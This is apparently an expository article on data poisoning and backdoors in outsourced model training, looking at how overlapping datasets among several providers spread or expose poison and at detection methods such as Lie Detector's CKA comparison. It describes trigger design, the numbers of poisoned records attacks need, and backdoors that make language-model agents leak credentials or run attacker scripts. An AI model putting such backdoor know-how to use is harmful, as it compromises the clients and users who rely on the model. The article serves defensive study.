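# Data poisoning when training is outsourced to several providers with overlapping datasets

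## Outsourced training and the ways a provider can poison a model

In outsourced training, a client pays an outside provider to train a machine-learning model. Training a large neural network takes hardware and expertise that many organisations lack, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already selling the service in 2017. The provider handles the data and runs the training, so a dishonest one can interfere with both. The usual method is data poisoning, which means changing or adding training records so that the trained model misbehaves. A client can also divide the work among several providers, each holding part of the data, with some records held by more than one. This overlap can spread the poison or help to expose it, but even a single provider can poison the model it returns.

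### What the client sends and what comes back

The client usually specifies the model it wants. In *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the client gives the provider a clean dataset, the architecture (the number, type and size of the network's layers), the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and the learning paradigm (for example, learning from labelled examples). The provider trains the model without the client watching and returns its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training has adjusted.

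A client cannot reliably check a provider's work by having somebody repeat the training, even with the same data and the full recipe. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) explains that, because of parallel hardware and small numerical differences, a provider cannot promise an exactly reproducible result, or can do so only at a high cost. Two honest runs therefore produce different parameters, and a provider can hide poisoning in the difference between them.

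*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a small example using MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The researchers copied a random selection of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the ordinary images are always dark, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version, they labelled every copied 3 as a "4", every copied 4 as a "5", and so on. A network trained on the originals and the copies reads ordinary digits correctly but misreads digits with the bright pixel. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pixel that activates it is called the trigger.

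The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned, but researchers do not all calculate it the same way. Gu and colleagues' method adds poisoned copies to the training set. Adding 6,000 copies to MNIST's 60,000 training images would give a rate of 6,000/66,000, or 9.1%. In Wang and colleagues' method, the attacker alters existing records, so poisoning 6,000 images would give a rate of 10%. The difference is small here but grows with the number of poisoned images. Adding a poisoned copy of every image gives a rate of 50%, while altering every image gives 100%.

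Two further numbers describe the finished model, and Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define both. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants. (With ten equally common classes and a single target class, a perfectly innocent model would score an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class anyway, unless the tester leaves those out.)

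An attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) to be high. In the version of the attack that shifts every digit by one, Gu and colleagues measured an average clean error of 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network, and an ASR above 99%. They also tried all 90 ways of turning one chosen digit into another, and clean error never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

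### Why the model passes inspection

*BadNets* is the origin of the threat model that most later work on outsourced training adopts or modifies. The client does not fully trust the provider, so it holds back some labelled data, the validation set, and accepts the returned parameters $\Theta'$ only if accuracy on that data reaches a target $a^*$:

$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

The target might come from a simpler model that the client trained in-house, from experience with the task, or from the contract. The provider has to meet this target and also make the model's answers differ from an honest model's whenever the trigger is present. It can do this without seeing the validation set, by training a good model that also contains a backdoor. The validation images don't contain the trigger, so a high score on them is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

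The acceptance test does catch cruder sabotage, such as poisoning that raises the error on ordinary inputs in general. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this "indiscriminate" poisoning. It uses "targeted" for poisoning that makes the model misclassify a few particular inputs, which the test could miss for much the same reason it could miss a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also poisoned a detector trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

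Average clean accuracy was 90.0% for the honest detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones. But with the bomb trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a client that set a target for each class might have rejected that model. The flower-trigger model would have been harder to catch, because its clean accuracy on speed-limit signs was 84.7% and its overall average was slightly above the honest detector's.

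### Who can tamper with what

*BadNets* assumes the provider can do anything during training, including poisoning the data, changing the learning rate, or setting parameters by hand. This is a training-level attacker, who controls both the records and the training procedure. A data-level attacker can change only the records. Cinà and colleagues make the same distinction from the victim's side, separating users who train their own models on data from untrusted sources from those who send the whole training job to an untrusted party.

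Whether an attacker controls the training or only the data matters a good deal when judging a defence. Gao and colleagues rate outsourcing as the easiest setting for an attacker, with an attack success rate usually close to 100%, and point out that a provider who knows which detector the client uses can train the model to evade it. An attacker who controls only the data cannot do this, and may also have to get the poisoned records past a human reviewer, which is why some attackers keep the labels correct and alter only the images. Even the MNIST attack was not purely data-level, because in some instances Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and the batch size before training would converge.

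When several parties are involved, one may supply the data and another may train the model. For example, a hospital might contribute scans that a cloud company trains on. A provider that trains on its own data does both, and even an honest one can return a backdoored model if someone poisoned the records before it bought or downloaded them.

The term "semi-honest" causes confusion here because Wang and colleagues use it differently from cryptographers. In cryptography, a semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way (Aumann and Lindell, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*). A semi-honest party in this sense might read the client's medical records but would not poison them. Wang and colleagues use the term for a provider that appears to follow the client's instructions but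 secretly plants a backdoor. Their provider is honest only in that it does not interfere with the client's later checks. A cryptographer would call it malicious, or perhaps "covert", which Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011) defines as willing to follow any strategy but not wanting to be caught.

### How often attackers can reach the data

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that they could. To exploit a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to give the deployed model an input containing the trigger. Only 4.7% of respondents said that third parties had both kinds of access.

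These numbers are low, but they mostly concern strangers. A hired provider has the data because the client sent it, so the survey does not measure the risk from outsourcing. Two of its other results are more relevant to that risk. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, training them a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In the same survey, about 17% of the respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders had drawn more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could have poisoned it beforehand.

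The survey also gives a reason to be careful with published attack results. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents got between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded at poisoning rates as low as 0.005%.

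TrojAI was a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report is more recent than the survey, but describes individual cases rather than giving percentages. The programme's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, and they write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild. They also describe break-ins that would have made such an attack possible. The security company Wiz got into the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face and reached customers' private material. At ByteDance, an intern allegedly sabotaged model training. The attacker could therefore be an employee or another customer on the same machines, and not only the provider's management.

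### The limits of examining one model

The lack of known backdoors in the wild is reassuring only to the extent that detectors work. The TrojAI programme assumes a situation like the client's, in which a third party develops the model and the buyer has to examine what it receives. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify which models had them.

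Weight analysis and trigger inversion were the most successful approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, though it requires much more computing. Detectors of both kinds tended to overfit to the models their developers tuned them on. Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts that look like a planted trigger, which raises the false positive rate, the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

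In one of the programme's experiments, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose backdoors had an attack success rate above 95%. On models with weaker backdoors, the worst of the four did roughly as well as guessing. The test was small, with 12 models in the weaker group, and in an earlier round on question answering, performance typically dropped only slightly. Still, an attacker who can accept a trigger that works only some of the time may be much harder to find.

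Detection can work better with more resources. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer. It trains a pool of fewer than 30 clean and poisoned models on hardware it trusts, then measures how far the provider's model lies from the clean ones. This distance often separated clean and poisoned models completely. However, a client that outsources because it cannot train a model itself could not use this method.

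Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a provider can plant an undetectable backdoor, meaning that no algorithm running in a reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

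How strong the result is depends on what the client can see:

- **The client can only query the model.** The provider can backdoor any model at all, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Only the holder of the key can produce signatures, so nobody else can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
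- **The client can read every parameter and all the training data.** Here the proof covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, in which training fits a simple classifier on top of randomly drawn features, and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detection would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe to be hard (certain lattice problems in one case, planted clique or sparse principal component analysis in the other).

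Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is right in the sense that no efficient test catches every backdoor. Tests may still catch some, and the stronger of the two proofs does not cover the deep networks that clients usually buy. Both constructions also require an attacker who controls the training process. The researchers think data poisoning would probably be detectable, because it tends to leave statistical traces.

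One proposal is for the provider to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed computation, using random numbers supplied by the client. The proof would take the provider considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also only suits clients that know exactly what computation they want, and many are paying for expertise as well as hardware.

### Hiring more than one provider

Gao and colleagues had proposed a less demanding defense in 2020. The client gives the same job to several providers that do not collude (their example is Microsoft and Google), runs each input through all the returned models, and accepts the majority's answer. A backdoor exists only in a tampered model, and even if every provider is malicious, they are unlikely to have chosen the same trigger. Suppose three providers each plant a different one. An image with the first provider's trigger fools the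 first model, but the other two outvote it. With only two providers, a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement, but the client at least knows not to rely on the answer.

Each provider trains separately and returns a finished model, which the client can examine and compare with the other providers' models. In federated learning, by contrast, many participants keep their data to themselves and train one model together by repeatedly sending updates to a central server.

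Gao and colleagues gave the idea one paragraph and no experiment, though later researchers have developed voting schemes with provable guarantees. Its weakness is the assumption that different providers will end up with different triggers, which can fail when their datasets overlap. If several providers hold the same poisoned records, every provider that trains on them can learn the same trigger, even if the providers are honest and never communicate. If enough of them do, the majority vote returns the attacker's answer.

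## How shared records carry poison from one provider to another

How far a poisoned record spreads depends on how many providers hold a copy of it. Let $D$ be the set of distinct records, number the providers from 1 to $n$, and let $S_i$ be the part of $D$ that provider $i$ trains on. The overlap fraction is the share of one provider's records that a second provider also holds:

$$o_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i|}$$

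The overlap fraction between two providers depends on whose dataset is the denominator. If a cloud company holds 100,000 scans, including all 1,000 of the scans a hospital holds, the hospital's overlap fraction with the company is 100%, but the company's with the hospital is 1%.

The overlap fraction compares only two providers at a time, so we also use $m(x)$, the number of providers that hold a particular record $x$. This number is 1 for a private record and at least 2 for a shared record.

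Suppose a client has 50,000 distinct records and five providers. All five providers hold the same 10,000 records, and each also holds 8,000 that no other provider has. Each provider has 18,000 records, so the overlap fraction between any two is 10,000/18,000, or about 56%. Together they hold 90,000 copies, an average of 1.8 per record.

### Four places where poison can enter

An attacker can poison a data source before the client distributes any data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a passive form, in which the attacker puts corrupted data on the web and waits for someone to collect it, and an active form, in which the attacker sends it directly to the people building the dataset. If the attacker alters 180 of the 10,000 records that all five providers will hold, each provider gets 180 poisoned records out of 18,000, a poisoning rate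 of 1%. To reach the same rate at five providers with no records in common, the attacker would have to alter 900 records.

An outsider probably won't know which records the client will share. If the attacker poisons 180 of the 50,000 records at random, about 36 will be shared and 144 will be private, with about 29 of the private ones going to each provider. Each provider then holds about 65 poisoned records, a rate of 0.36%.

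A malicious provider can also poison its own private records. If it alters 180 of them, its own poisoning rate is 1% and the other providers' rates are zero. Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar position in federated learning, where a participant controls all the data and labels on its own device but has access to only a small part of the whole training set.

The provider can instead alter 180 of the shared records, but only in its own copy. The effect on its own rate is the same, but the other four providers still hold the originals, which could reveal the change. A provider with plenty of private records has little reason to take this risk. This kind of attack is more likely when almost everything is shared, or when the attacker is someone else who doesn't know what the other providers hold. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions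 one such attacker, a "man in the middle" who gets between the client and the company doing the training.

Finally, a provider may pass altered records on to the others, which can happen if the client pays it to label or clean the shared data for everybody. If all the others receive the altered version, the result is the same as poisoning the source. If only two of them do, those two and the provider that altered the records have a poisoning rate of 1%, and three out of five is enough to win a majority vote. The provider could also add 180 new records instead of altering old ones. The recipients' poisoning rate would be almost the same (180/18,180, or 0.99%), and nobody would have clean originals to compare the new records with.

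### What pooling does to the rate

The client might also combine the five datasets and have somebody train a single model on everything. The poisoning rate then depends on whether it removes duplicates. If it keeps them, each record counts once for every provider that holds it. Writing $P$ for the set of records poisoned at the source or in one provider's private data, the pooled rate is:

$$\frac{\sum_{x \in P} m(x)}{\sum_{x \in D} m(x)}$$

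If 180 shared records are poisoned, they make up 900 of the 90,000 records when duplicates are counted, or 1%. If 180 private records are poisoned instead, they make up 180 of the 90,000, or 0.2%. Without duplicates, the rate in both cases is 180 of 50,000, or 0.36%.

| Which records the attacker poisons | Rate at each provider | Pooled, duplicates kept | Pooled, exact duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
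| 180 shared records, at the source | 1% at all five | 1% | 0.36% |
| 180 random records, at the source | about 0.36% at all five | about 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 180 private records of one provider | 1% at one, 0% at four | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| One provider's own copies of 180 shared records | 1% at one, 0% at four | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| 180 shared records, altered by one provider and passed to two others | 1% at three, 0% at two | 0.6% | 0.36% |

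Removing duplicates dilutes poison in shared records but concentrates poison in private ones. A client that doesn't know where the poison is can't tell which effect deduplication is having.

In the last two rows of the table, the altered copies no longer match the originals, so software that removes exact duplicates keeps both versions. The client could instead match copies by record number and keep one copy of each record. If it picks a copy at random, about 36 of the 180 poisoned records survive when one provider altered its copies, and about 108 survive when three providers hold the altered version. If it keeps the most common version, none survive in the one-provider case, but all 180 survive in the three-provider case.

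### Why common poison is hard to see

Comparing models works only if they make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a formula for this that comes from earlier research on software reliability. Ghanem applies it to AI systems that write programs and AI systems that check them, but it works equally well for two classifiers. Let $f_i(x)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives the attacker's answer on input $x$. The probability that both models do so on a randomly chosen input, assuming their remaining errors are independent, is:

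$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[f_1]\,E[f_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(f_1, f_2)$$

We would expect the product if the two models failed on unrelated inputs. The covariance is positive when they tend to fail on the same inputs.

Suppose 1% of inputs carry a trigger, and two providers trained on the same poison. Each model gives the attacker's answer on 95% of triggered inputs and never on other inputs, so each fails on 0.95% of all inputs. Both models fail together about once in 111 inputs, because the same trigger activates both backdoors. If their failures were unrelated, this would happen about once in 11,000 inputs. Suppose instead that the poison was in the first provider's private records. The second model never gives the attacker's answer, so the two never fail together, and they disagree on 95% of triggered inputs, compared with 9.5% when both trained on the poison.

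So poison common to all the providers makes their models agree in their fault, and comparing them reveals little. Poison local to one provider makes its model differ from the rest. Ghanem makes a similar point about security software: two vendors can be independent in management and money and still share blind spots, because they trained on the same data or started from the same model. (For the full case of AI systems that build, defend and attack software, Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has directly measured yet.)

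A client can see even local poison in the models' answers only if it has an input with the trigger. Some methods avoid this by comparing the models' internal representations of inputs, for example with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

Malicious providers with no records in common can still agree on a trigger, and their models would then fail together. Models trained on exactly the same poison, on the other hand, may not learn it equally well. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) retested several attacks that hide the poison in images with plausible labels. Two of them succeeded 92% and 88% of the time under roughly their original conditions, but only 51% and 19% of the time when training included random flips and crops, a very common practice. If only one provider used flips and crops, its model might disagree with another provider's even if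 both were trained on the same poison. I wouldn't rely on this against cruder attacks with a visible patch and a wrong label, which are usually much easier for a model to learn.

### When copies of a record conflict

Providers that hold the same record should have identical copies, and the client can check this without collecting the data again. Each provider computes a cryptographic hash of every record, a short code that changes if any pixel changes. It sends the client a list of record numbers, hashes and labels, and the client compares the entries for each shared record.

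If one provider altered its own copies of 180 shared records, the client will find 180 conflicts, each with one provider against four. But the check needs some care:

- The client has to match records by number. If it matches them by hash, an altered copy looks like a private record that nobody else holds.
- The providers have to hash the same file format. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash even if nobody has tampered with it.
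- Comparing labels alone isn't enough, because some attackers alter the image and leave the label correct. Labels can also conflict for innocent reasons, such as two radiologists disagreeing about a scan.

A conflict shows that at least one copy is wrong, but not which one. Going with the majority works when one provider has altered only its own copy, but fails when that provider has passed the altered version to two others, because three of the five copies are then poisoned. With two holders, there is no majority. It is much better for the client to hash the data itself before sending it out, so that it can identify altered copies directly. It can also check private records this way, provided that it supplied them. Cinà and colleagues also recommend restricting who may change training data and keeping an audit trail of who did, which would help the client find out how a conflict arose.

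None of this helps if the poison was in the source, since all five copies and the client's are identical. Somebody has to look at the records. If 180 of the 10,000 shared records are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 250 at random has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer may not recognize it as poisoned, though, because a slightly altered image with the right label is harder to spot than a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

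More seriously, a provider can show the client one dataset and train on another. It can submit hashes of the clean records, then train on a poisoned version that nobody else sees. Collecting the hashes before training stops the provider from changing its list later, but doesn't prove that it trained on those records. To check that, the client needs evidence about the training itself, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation or results from a second provider that repeats some of the steps.

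Comparing copies is therefore mainly a defence against data-level attackers, such as an intruder who tampers with an honest provider's storage. It can also catch a malicious provider that passes altered records to honest ones, because the honest providers report the hashes of the records they received.

### Whether the rate or the number matters

Suppose again that an attacker poisons 180 of the 50,000 records at random before the client distributes them. The client could give each of the five providers a separate set of 10,000 records, one of the overlapping sets of 18,000, or all 50,000. The average poisoning rate is 0.36% in every case, but the average number of poisoned records per provider is 36 with separate sets, 65 with overlapping sets and 180 with full copies. Overlap therefore makes the attack easier if a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned records, but makes no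 difference if it depends on the rate.

Research on image classifiers has mostly reported the poisoning rate, which is the percentage of training images that are poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tests five rates from 0.1% to 10% on four datasets. A rate of 0.1% means 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images, and 100 in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already argued that the percentage "is not a useful metric for comparisons", because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the dataset.

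The best-known evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

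The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document had an excerpt of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

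This comparison changes model size along with dataset size, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might be offsetting the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text help rule this out, as do the fine-tuning experiments, which held the model fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and found that varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a similar experiment that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

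"Near-constant" is not quite constant. The curve that the researchers fitted to the Llama results is

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is here the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples means that the attacker needs about three more poisoned ones to reach the same ASR. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so this is only a rough guide.

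The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the training is done. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. A malicious provider can choose the higher learning rate. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

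### Later tests of the finding

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a more harmful backdoor, which makes an AI agent send the user's login details to an attacker. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 would have been 49% of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

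Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. A provider with a small dataset may therefore have trouble adding enough poison to create a backdoor without making it noticeable.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that a small number of poisoned documents is enough. Its backdoor makes an agent download and run an attacker's script, and has to survive several rounds of clean training after the poisoned stage. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the training text gave a success rate of 20.0%. Cutting this to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents,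 gave 1.4%. That is a far weaker result than Souly and colleagues got with a tenth as many documents, though their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. However, Hu and colleagues did only one run at each rate, and they kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and the rate fell together. We therefore can't tell which of the two weakened the attack.

If the attacker just wants to make the model worse in general, the rate does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

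$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the length of training. If this holds for the five providers, pooling their data and keeping duplicates would cut the damage from one provider's private poison by a factor of $5^a$, because the rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The same formula gives no such benefit when the poison is in records that all five hold.

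### What this means for small subsets

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports the experiment closest to the 50,000-record example. The experiment reproduces the patch attack from *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, where poisoning 75 of 50,000 images (0.15%) was enough for a very effective backdoor. If 75 were also enough for a provider with 18,000 records, an attacker could reach all five providers by poisoning only 75 of the shared records. An attacker who chose records at random would need to poison about 208 for each provider to receive 75 on average.

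With 180 random poisoned records, each provider would get about 65 if the datasets overlapped, which is uncomfortably close to 75, and about 36 if they were separate. That wider margin may not be enough to protect them, because 75 poisoned records worked on a larger dataset and fewer might also work. Image classifiers also usually go through their training data many times, while Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Llama went through theirs once. A few poisoned images could have more effect when the model sees each of them repeatedly.

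The amount and kind of clean data can also matter in a way that neither the rate nor the number captures. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poison stronger. In one of their experiments they took a small network that could already read MNIST digits, and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. On test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, the network answered "7" only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. (On the digits 0 to 4 themselves, the patch almost always worked either way.)

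Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show the network whether the patch or the digit is responsible for the label "7". Clean images of the same digits without the patch settle the question. They found the same effect in language models, and describe it with a simple regression model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $L$ is the strength of the backdoor from 0 to 1, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and closely matching clean data, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples.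 But clean data cannot raise the strength above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so the attacker still needs enough poisoned examples.

For a client with several providers, the same 180 poisoned records could therefore do little in one provider's dataset and a lot in another's, depending on the private records around them. The client also can't clear a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone. Pooling the datasets could make matters worse. If one provider has altered its copies of shared records, the pooled data also contains four clean copies of each original, and this kind of contrast strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Nobody seems to have tested this with overlapping providers. A useful experiment would keep the number of poisoned records fixed while changing the amount of clean data, then keep the poisoning rate fixed while changing the number of poisoned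 records, using datasets as small as those the providers would get.

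## Comparing the models of two providers: Lie Detector

A client that hires two providers for the same job can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. Lie Detector, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, searches for a pattern that makes one model give a fixed answer and that the two models process very differently. If only one provider planted a backdoor, its trigger is such a pattern.

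Lie Detector assumes that both providers train independently on the same dataset, so the overlap is 100%, and that a dishonest provider poisons its own copy. The detailed settings are in appendices. The main text doesn't specify how the researchers simulated the two providers' datasets, and none of its experiments involves providers that share only part of their data.

### How CKA compares two models

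Two networks that start from different random parameters can learn the same thing but store it in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) instead compares networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a high score when inputs that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

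The client runs the same $n$ images through both networks and records the activations (the neurons' outputs) at one layer. This gives a matrix $A_1$ for the first network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and a matrix $A_2$ for the second. For each network the client then computes

$$K = H A A^{T} H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts each neuron's average over the images. Each entry of $K$ then measures how similarly the network treats two of the images. CKA compares the two matrices:

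$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\sqrt{\|K_1\|_F^2 \, \|K_2\|_F^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The denominator uses the sum of squared entries in each matrix to scale the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the two layers can have different numbers of neurons as long as the images are the same. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), CKA reliably matches the corresponding layers of networks that differ only in their random starts, which several other measures fail to do.

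For a tiny example, take two pictures of cats, two pictures of dogs, and two models with one neuron each. The first model gives the pictures the values 0, 0, 2 and 2. The second gives them 0, 1, 4 and 5. Subtracting the averages leaves $a = (-1, -1, 1, 1)$ and $b = (-2.5, -1.5, 1.5, 2.5)$. With only one neuron per model, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(a \cdot b)^2}{|a|^2 \, |b|^2} = \frac{8^2}{4 \times 17} = 0.94$$

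The score is high because both models separate the cats from the dogs, even though the second model uses larger numbers.

Adding a trigger to all four pictures doesn't change the first model's values, because that model is clean. The second model has a backdoor and gives every picture a value near 10, say 9, 10, 10 and 10. Subtracting the average leaves $(-0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, and CKA falls to $1^2 / (4 \times 0.75) = 0.33$.

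Wang and colleagues measured a similar fall in real networks. ResNet-18 is a common image classifier, and CLIP matches images with captions.

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

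The gap is small in the first layer and large in the fourth, which in ResNet-18 means the last of four groups of layers. The researchers suggest that a trigger distorts deeper layers more because they hold more abstract features, and they use the fourth layer in the detector. They don't say what they compared each backdoored model with. It was probably a clean model, but a model with a different backdoor could also produce low scores.

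### Recovering a candidate trigger

The client doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. It takes about 1,000 clean images and alters every image $x$ in the same way:

$$x' = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x$$

The pattern $p$ is an image, and the mask $m$ controls how much of it shows at each pixel ($\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel). A mask value of 1 replaces the image's pixel with the pattern's, 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between mix the two. For a 4×4 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, the ideal mask would be 1 on 16 of the 1,024 pixels and 0 everywhere else.

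The client then adjusts the mask and the pattern step by step, leaving both models alone, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\beta \, \ell(f(x'), t) + \alpha \, \mathrm{CKA}(f_1, f_2, x') + \lambda \left( \|m\|_1 + \|p\|_1 \right)$$

The first term, the output loss, is small when the suspect model $f$ assigns the altered images to a target class $t$. The CKA term is small when the two models represent the altered images differently. The last term is a size penalty that adds up the absolute values in the mask and the pattern. Without it, the search could paste a picture of the target class over the whole image, which even a clean model would assign to $t$. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weight of each term.

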